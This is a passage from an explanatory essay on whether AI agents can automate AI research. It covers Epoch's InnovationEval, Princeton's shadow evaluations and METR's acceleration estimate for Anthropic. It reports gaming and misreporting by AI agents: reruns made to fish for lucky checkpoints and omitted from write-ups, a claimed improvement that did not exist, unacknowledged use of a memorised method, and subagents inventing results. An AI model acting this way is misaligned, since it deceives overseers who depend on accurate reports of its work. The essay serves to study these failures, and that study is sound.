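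*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that self-distillation like SDPO's can converge to a policy worse than the best available, and proposes a different training objective. The agents in Epoch's test therefore had to match a good recent idea rather than find the best possible one.

### What the agents achieved

Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Each model had to think of a method, program it, test it, analyse the results and decide when to stop, all on its own. Epoch had already chosen the question and the measure of success, so the task didn't require the judgement needed for research without a score. Kirgis and colleagues tested that judgement.

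The result is the agent's gain over the existing method as a share of SDPO's gain. The performance gap recovered in Anthropic's experiment is also a share. On a generous reading, Sol reached 35%, but its method made training much slower and appeared to copy earlier techniques that Sol had access to.

To allow for the slower training, Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of elapsed time. Suppose SDPO beats the existing method by 10 points after ten hours. An agent's method beats the existing method by 3.5 points after the same number of training steps, but takes fifteen hours to complete them. After ten hours, it has completed only two thirds of the steps, and its lead might be just 1.5 points. Its share of SDPO's gain would then be 15% instead of 35%. Sol's actual share was also 15% after this adjustment, counting only the part of its method that fell within the task.

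The lower figure better indicates whether Sol's method was useful, because anyone can give the existing method more training time. The 35% still has some relevance, since a developer with plenty of computing power might accept slower training in return for a better final model. But neither figure is close to the human result, and the problem of novelty applies to both.

Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Its write-up nevertheless reported an improvement.

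### Lucky reruns and borrowed ideas

When the two models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by luck. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's write-up left them out.

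Such reruns matter a lot when the real gains are small. In one of the SDPO paper's setups, the average of three runs had a standard error of 0.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for a single run. The best of five such runs would score about 1.4 points too high on average. SDPO's advantage on the programming problems was 7.6 points, so an agent could appear to achieve 18% of it by luck, which is more than Sol's adjusted result.

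The descriptions of the methods were misleading in a less obvious way. Both models explained at length mechanisms that did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work that their reasoning showed they had used. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could have checked each statement, found nothing false, and still believed that the agents had invented something useful.

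Owen and Bye think the reruns are probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, a person has to inspect the code, the experiment logs and the earlier literature before relying on the result, which uses up some of the time that automation was supposed to save. Epoch's researchers had to do this checking to get a clear score.

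### When the models knew the answer

Agents may do poorly in the main test because they didn't think of a good enough method or because they couldn't make one work. Epoch's follow-ups help to tell these explanations apart, because the models had access to the human idea.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 after Epoch designed the task but before it published the results. Both models had more recent training data, which probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised details of it. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO" while working. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory.

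Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It presented another change as its main innovation, but that change contributed little to its score. Finally, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three attempts matched the original score.

The Fable 5 experiment is the clearest evidence that the missing idea wasn't the only obstacle. The same model had already attempted the task without the paper, and giving it the paper didn't close the gap. Astra's higher score is harder to interpret because Astra was a newer model and also remembered the method.

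The original paper helps explain why the method is difficult to carry out. If the teacher changes as quickly as the student, training becomes unstable. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of this version peaked at 36.1%, below the 41.2% of the method it was meant to replace. Keeping the teacher fixed gave 48.8%, and letting it change slowly gave about 50%. Another natural choice, showing the teacher the student's original attempt along with the feedback, lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5% because the teacher then tended to stick to that attempt.

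The choice of model matters too. SDPO worked better than group-relative policy optimisation on larger models, but worse on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was apparently too weak to use the feedback well. A researcher who tried the idea on a small model first, to save computing time, could easily conclude that it didn't work. Epoch's account doesn't establish that Fable 5.1 made any of these mistakes, but they can cause a correct idea to give bad results in several experiments in a row.

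This complicates the view of the AI researchers interviewed in Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, who considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. Their view still seems right for established procedures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol, given a brief prompt, found the training settings, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script for another OpenAI model. To make a new method work, an agent also has to work out whether a bad result comes from the idea, a programming error or an unsuitable setting before it abandons the idea.

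"Execution" covers two different abilities. One is running a complicated training process from start to finish, which Sol could do. The other is reproducing the benefit of a new method, which Fable 5 couldn't do even when given the method's description. This second ability includes some scientific judgement, and it may improve more slowly than programming.

### Why a clear score wasn't enough

Even if self-improvement needs right answers, InnovationEval suggests that a clear target is not enough to automate research, at least with these models and this budget. The agents had a numerical target and could run experiments to measure their progress towards it, but they failed.

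This is partly because even a perfect checker can select a right answer only if the agent produces one. In research, the score can rank the methods an agent has tried, but it doesn't show which method to try next. A low score also doesn't show whether a promising method is wrong or just badly implemented.

The compute needed for each attempt makes this worse. Each training run in the SDPO paper's science and tool-use experiments took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would allow 125 runs, enough to test 25 ideas if each needed five runs to test properly. If each idea had a 1% chance of matching SDPO, the agent would have only a 22% chance of success (1 − 0.99²⁵), even if it measured every result perfectly. With ten times the budget, the chance would rise to 92%. A clear score is more useful when attempts take little compute or when the agent can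 choose promising ones.

In the image-classifier contest, where training takes about two seconds, this choice depended on the model. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable 5, working towards the same kind of score, found a technique that was new to the contest, so its failure in Epoch's test doesn't mean it can never find anything new.

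The tasks also had different starting points. Anthropic's agents made large gains in weak-to-strong supervision, where the best human-tuned method had recovered only 23% of the gap. In post-training, the existing method already included many improvements, so the easy gains were probably gone. An agent can use a score to make a series of small improvements, but matching SDPO probably required changing what information the training used.

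### One paper and two agents

Epoch tested models against only one paper. Its method, SDPO, may have been unusually hard to discover or implement, and the agents might have done better with a different one. Epoch also ran too few attempts to estimate how often an agent would succeed over repeated runs. The results show that a score isn't always enough for current agents to match a recent innovation, but they are too limited to estimate how much of AI research agents can do.

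The test also holds agents to a high human standard. Jonas Hübotter came up with the SDPO project in the summer of 2025 and worked on it full-time until the paper appeared the following January, with help from ten co-authors. Epoch chose the paper after it had succeeded, while many human research projects never produce a better method. If one project in twenty achieved a gain this large, most human teams would fail the same test. To compare agents with typical researchers, Epoch would have to give people the same starting code and computing budget and count their failures as well.

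A larger computing budget might have helped the agents, but it would also have allowed more lucky reruns. Comparing agents with different budgets, using fresh runs of their final methods to remove the luck, would show whether they lacked time or had run out of good ideas.

Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also find rapid improvement in the abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. This difficulty is acute for InnovationEval, because once a model has trained on the target paper, a higher score may reflect better research ability or better memory, as it did with Astra. Epoch plans to expand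 and repeat the test, and will need new papers to keep measuring invention.

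## Agents given the research question of an unpublished paper

Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score, so they could at least measure whether one training method beat another. Many research questions have no such score. For example, no program can measure how close a paper has come to explaining a chatbot's personality. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, a team centred at Princeton University, gave agents two questions of this kind, and researchers who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

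They call the method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper on it without seeing the original. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would any conference submission. Since their findings are not yet public, the agent can't look them up or remember them from training, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did in Epoch's test.

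### Two questions and six days

Both original papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personalities of language models. Training a model to be cheerful changes its adjustable numbers, and subtracting the old numbers from the new ones gives a direction for cheerfulness. Its research question was whether researchers can use such directions to break a personality into parts, measure it and control it.

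The other paper, from the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. If new patients differ from earlier ones, the model's accuracy can fall without anyone noticing, because the true outcomes arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that used the model's inner workings and went off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed harmlessly, as when a hospital switches units of measurement.

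Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits, its own computer and web access. Each agent had five days, and the researchers added a sixth when the first drafts fell short. They also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for more readable rewrites. The original authors phrased the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

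The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked the five traits by hand and that its measurements might be circular, because it trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait in their output. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, had one main objection, which was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none could. The alarm it recommended instead closely resembled published ones.

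### What the agents could do

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU-hours, wrote long literature reviews and collected outside reviews by email. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. Most expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Their predictions about the papers were more accurate, with a median chance of 30% that the authors would rate one a weak accept or better.

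Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Training a model on narrow harmful examples can make it misbehave in general. Africa was interested in a minor finding that this did not happen when the agent trained a model only on the style of such examples. Even this finding is uncertain, since Africa also suspected that the agent had failed to produce the misbehaviour largely because its datasets were small.

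The agents were also honest, unlike those in several earlier experiments. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant score gaming. Subagents, copies of the model that an agent can start for separate jobs, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five cases.

### Five ways the research failed

Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five recurring failures, one of which was misjudging how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The tables agent tested its alarm almost entirely on artificial changes to its data and tried real ones only at the end. The alarm scored 0.76 on the artificial changes and 0.60 on the real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An experienced researcher would probably have looked for real examples much earlier.

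The agents also responded uncreatively to setbacks. The personality agent had planned to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour. When an early test showed no such effect, the agent dropped the claim and built the paper around a negative finding. Africa noted that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

The agents rarely backtracked far enough. The tables agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining hundred or so defending the conclusion that nothing would work. It could have given a fresh subagent the original question without the history of failures. Both agents routinely used subagents for other purposes, but they seldom used them to start again.

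The agents also judged time and money poorly. The personality agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and were encouraged to spend it. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models' estimates of how long tasks take come from human writing and don't reflect that a model can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

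Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions over several days. Both submitted papers that ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper unread. One never used its $60 credit for the best AI reviewing tool available.

The researchers then repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The earlier agents had underspent, but this one used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found and used a real dataset and registered its hypotheses in advance. But its experiments were again too small, its contribution wasn't new, and its figures were misformatted. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from the original authors for this paper, so the repeat is stronger evidence for their diagnosis of the failures than for the scores.

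### Criticism without a change of plan

The agents received plenty of criticism. A subagent that saw only each finished draft and a NeurIPS review form never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the experts later found. Before Nguyen complained of "a huge leap", the subagent had pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing better exists. It had also called the personality traits hand-picked and questioned whether a fixed word list could measure wordiness.

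The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but no more informative. Limiting a claim to the six statistics that failed makes it true, but the hospital still has no alarm. Answering the criticism required a new experiment or a new idea.

The way the feedback was presented may have contributed. The AI reviews included the experts' most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The usual verdict, "Weak Reject", suggests that a paper needs more work, while the experts thought these papers needed a different approach. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents relied too much on that recommendation and cited it in their final reports, although the other tools were far more critical. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*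 (2026) also warns against trusting this reviewer alone.

### A missing training signal, or models that aren't good enough yet

Kirgis and colleagues see signs that models can judge research better than they can produce it, and they think developers could make quick progress by using a reliable judge to train models through reinforcement learning. But they can't tell whether their AI reviewer was reliable, because both of the agents' papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both. In terms of the earlier rule, these runs suggest that the reviewer rarely accepts bad work (a low b), but they contain no evidence about how often it accepts good work (a). Running the same reviewer on the original unpublished papers, mixed with others of known quality, would provide some of that evidence.

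A verdict that never changes is also useless as a reward, but more detailed grading could help. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had scientists at US national laboratories propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. These agents would have learned nothing from a reward for meeting all the conditions, but a reward for each condition met could separate better papers from worse ones. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so an agent could learn to meet them all and still write a dull paper.

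There is also evidence that better models will avoid some of these failures. In trial runs of the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 without reasoning wrote much worse papers and only skimmed the literature. In the nanoGPT speedruns, the stronger models went back to rejected ideas, which the agents here failed to do. Several of the failures are also easy to score, because a program can count pages, hours of exploration and unspent dollars, so developers can train models on these directly.

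However, a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, made a similar mistake when the researchers had it improve the harness after the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example. Some co-authors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, others to an inability to let go of a first interpretation. A harness that regularly forces a fresh start might fix the second problem but not the first.

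Both explanations are probably partly right. Agents should get better at budgeting and following instructions with ordinary training, because the results are easy to check. It is harder to train them to judge when an honest negative result isn't worth publishing, because an expert in the field has to correct them. If future agents keep to the page limit and spend their budgets well, but experts still reject their papers for the same reasons, the case for a missing signal will be much stronger.

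### Peer review as an answer key

Scientists already use peer review to grade work that no program can check. Conferences send each paper to several researchers, who recommend accepting or rejecting it. Developers could treat the thousands of verdicts produced each year as right answers for training.

NeurIPS measured how consistent these verdicts are by having two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed in a second round. The last two figures are compatible. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects. Even so, the committees agreed far more often than chance, which would give them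 only about six shared acceptances.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the human committees with an AI reviewer that combines five separate reviews. The human figures come from the 2021 experiment. The AI figures come from another conference, ICLR, and are based on 2025 submissions, which the model could not have seen in training.

| Reviewer | Accepts papers that the reference decision accepted | Accepts papers that it rejected | Ratio |
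|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 48% | 17% | 2.8 |
| AI reviewer | 83% | 52% | 1.6 |

The AI reviewer and human reviewers both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of their success rates on accepted and rejected papers. But how well a reviewer filters papers depends on the ratio in the last column. If one paper in ten deserves acceptance, 24% of the papers a human committee selects would deserve it, compared with only 15% of the AI reviewer's selections. This calculation assumes that the reference decision is correct, though it is only another committee's opinion.

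Noise alone would not rule out peer review as a training signal, since both kinds of reviewer accept the better papers more often than the worse ones. Errors that reviewers share are a bigger problem, because training would teach a model to produce whatever impresses reviewers. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line, and they normally can't see the experiment logs. In Welleck's test, 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Someone who read only the paper could miss both problems. A training signal for research would therefore need to be based on the code and logs as well as the text.

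Human review is also slow. A conference takes months to judge an agent's paper, while an interpreter can check its code thousands of times a day.

### AI-written papers that passed review

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. The best-documented one was written by The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities that generates ideas, runs experiments, and writes and reviews its own papers. Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

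Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. The team picked the most promising results at each stage, and checked that the code worked and that the topic suited the workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. At that rate, three typical papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which was the workshop's theme. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

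Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard. Intology reports that ACL, a major conference on language processing, accepted Zochi's paper for its main proceedings in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers' objections. It isn't clear how much that help contributed to the paper.

Kirgis and colleagues add that developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Human committees accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee rejected. If ten weak papers each had that chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 84% of the time. An acceptance is therefore good evidence that a system can produce a passable paper, but little evidence of how often it does.

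### Choosing the question

The shadow evaluations didn't test what researchers call taste, the ability to choose a question worth answering, because the original authors supplied the questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested it in political economy and found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

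Most of the agents' bad decisions came after a disappointing result, and a study that has only been designed has no results yet. This could explain why the designs in political economy were good while the experiments in the agents' papers were badly designed. Hall and Myers also cite a more optimistic analysis of taste in experiments. By its estimate, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every quarter since the end of 2025 and is already above the level of human experts. Taste in experiments may be easier to train than taste in questions, because an experiment produces results within hours or days, while the value of a question can take years to become clear.

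### Objections and replies

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample. Their grades are for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed, and they plan to use more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

A further concern is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers, had solutions of their own, and were co-authors of the study. Africa remarked, in a side note not meant for the formal review, that the agent had missed the point of the original paper. But Nguyen's expertise partly favoured the agent, since Nguyen confirmed from experience that the signals it had tried don't work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have published the reviews so that other experts can judge. The agents' own AI reviewer, which had no competing solution, also rejected both papers.

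Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, argues in a *Nature* news story (carried in Chinese by Huxiu) that the agents had too few guardrails and that a more restrictive harness would easily solve some of the problems. That is plausible for the problems with page limits and budgets. OpenClaw also crashed repeatedly and had to be restarted 14 times in the tables run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its memory each time. But the personality run had the same kinds of failure despite crashing less, and so did the run in Codex.

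The agents' six days were also much less than the original authors took. Kirgis and colleagues answer that each agent had only one question from a longer paper, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not to their number. This is a good reply because the agents left so much money unspent. It would be stronger if researchers new to the question had been given the same six days for comparison.

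The team is also known for the view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say this view could have influenced the work, and they want people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations. They also leave open whether AI progress depends on this kind of research. They expect agents to bring quick gains where success is easy to verify, such as making AI systems cheaper to run, but they doubt these gains will lead to explosive progress, because the slowest part of the work limits the overall pace.

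## METR's measurement of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it can complete a project alone. An engineer who gets a working program in minutes instead of days can test more ideas, even if people still choose the ideas and judge the results. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code, and the engineers directed and reviewed it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's new production code.

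More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues, in a piece summarised in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The result depends on how much additional code increases research output. If a 1% increase in code raises output by a third of 1%, eight times the code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If it raises output by only a tenth of 1%, the gain is 23%.

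Asking staff how much AI helps them isn't much more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of estimating such effects. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company tests more directly how well a model can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an unreleased model. But a higher score doesn't show how much faster the company's models are improving.

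### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an attempt by outside researchers to measure that speed directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

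METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Well-specified tasks are ones that a program or a language model can grade (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate therefore covers work for which right answers are easiest to get.

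### From test scores to a speed-up

A single benchmark can't show a change of pace for long, because models soon solve almost all of it. METR therefore used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses them to fit the observed scores. In simplified form, the expected score is

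1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, and models three and four units above the difficulty score 95% and 98%. If a new model raises the score on an easy benchmark from 95% to 98% and on a hard one from 50% to 73%, both increases indicate the same one-unit gain in capability. The hard benchmark can therefore keep measuring progress after models answer almost every question on the easy one correctly.

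METR then plots the index against time and compares the slopes before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is that progress was 1.9 times as fast in the year after that date, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As a hypothetical example, if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would have risen by 19 points in that year, which would have taken about 23 months at the old rate.

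That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the old rate was higher and the acceleration smaller. In the invented example, an old rate of 13.6 points a year instead of 10 would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

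Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. Including the company's unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend. The difference matters because only a lasting change of pace would keep moving the company further ahead of its old trend.

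The index becomes less reliable as models approach the maximum score on its benchmarks, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In the example, a model that improves from 95% to 98% on a 500-question test gets only 15 more questions right. A few errors in the answer key can therefore distort the estimates for the strongest models, which determine the recent slope.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

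METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that applies to the part of the pace above the historical rate, AI adds 0.72 to a rate that would otherwise be about 1.18, for a total of 1.9. If the total is 1.4, the lower estimate, AI adds 0.32.

The benchmark trend can't establish this judgement about cause, because there is no comparison with the same people working at Anthropic without Claude. METR could confidently rule out the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, but it thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the current pace to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

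Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose what kinds of evidence were missing. However, it describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so outsiders can't assume that the unredacted report would settle the matter.

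METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, so the public wording was true but didn't tell readers how close to two the speed-up might be.

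Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold, which is met when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The benchmark estimate can't show on its own whether Anthropic has met the policy's threshold, because it covers only well-specified tasks and the policy refers to overall capabilities.

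### Longer tasks and weak judgement

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's broader update on public models. It extends METR's measure of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

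Equal multiples on this scale aren't always equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the older part of the trend, since the best models are now far beyond 30 minutes, so if anything, a steady doubling time can hide a recent acceleration.

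METR also added tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result matters here because Wen and colleagues had concluded that designing evaluations was becoming the main bottleneck in their own automated research, and people have to do that work if models can't yet.

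### How the remaining human work limits the gain

Suppose people spend 20 hours of a 100-hour research project choosing the question, planning the work and judging the results, and 80 hours on programming and experiments. If AI does the programming and experiments four times as fast, they take 20 hours and the whole project takes 40, which makes it 2.5 times as fast. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never be more than five times as fast.

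In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 4 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

The first row uses Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. If Claude did that 26% instantly but had no effect on the rest, research would be only about 1.4 times as fast. So if AI has caused most of a twofold acceleration, it must also be speeding up work that people still lead, for example by writing their code and analysing their data.

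The maximum speedup depends partly on how much time people must spend checking whether the agents' results are right. If checking takes them 10 extra hours, the human part of the 100-hour project grows from 20 hours to 30, and the maximum speedup falls from five times to 3.3. A program that reliably checks the results saves those hours.

The limit also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but the mix may change. When experiments were slow to program, a researcher might have spent a week deciding which of ten to run. If agents can prepare all ten overnight, the researcher can run them and look at the results, so experiments partly replace judgement. This is why economists' models, such as the one behind the eightfold-code calculation, often have no fixed limit. But extra experiments need extra compute, and their results don't show whether the question was worth asking.

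### The case that right answers will run short

Those who expect a slowdown argue that training AI on tasks a program can check will not enable it to do the rest of research, because right answers for the other work are slow and expensive to get and skill at checkable tasks may not transfer. Results on METR's judgement tasks support the concern about transfer, as do the agents' failures at open-ended research. On this view, a company can double its pace by automating the checkable work first, then slow down as the other work makes up a growing share of what remains.

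The best reply is that AI research depends less than most professions on skills outside code and mathematics. Much of it is programming and experiments with numerical results, so a shortage of right answers in law or history need not slow AI self-improvement. AI companies can also train models on their researchers' everyday decisions, although this helps less with choosing a research programme, because a company rarely makes that choice.

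Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to train open language models, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to building the next models but friction stops the gains from compounding freely. He reasons that automated research optimises narrow targets, that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, and that people and compute remain scarce. Many of the agents in Anthropic's undirected team settled on similar ideas, which is one such loss.

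Research can still accelerate despite these losses, as long as each generation of AI adds more than the one before. Lambert's argument holds only if the losses grow as the systems improve, or if the remaining discoveries become hard enough to cancel the gain. METR's figures suggest neither had happened at Anthropic by October 2026, at least on well-specified tasks.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that those tasks are a good guide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam assumes that these internal tasks better represent real research and that the gap will not close soon.

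A constant gap would delay automation more than prevent it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes about a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predicted. If that continued, the delay would keep increasing. But four months at one company is a short record, and the tasks may have changed as employees gave AI harder work. AI with short horizons can also still speed up research, since an engineer can give it many short tasks and combine the results.

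### The case that the loop will keep accelerating

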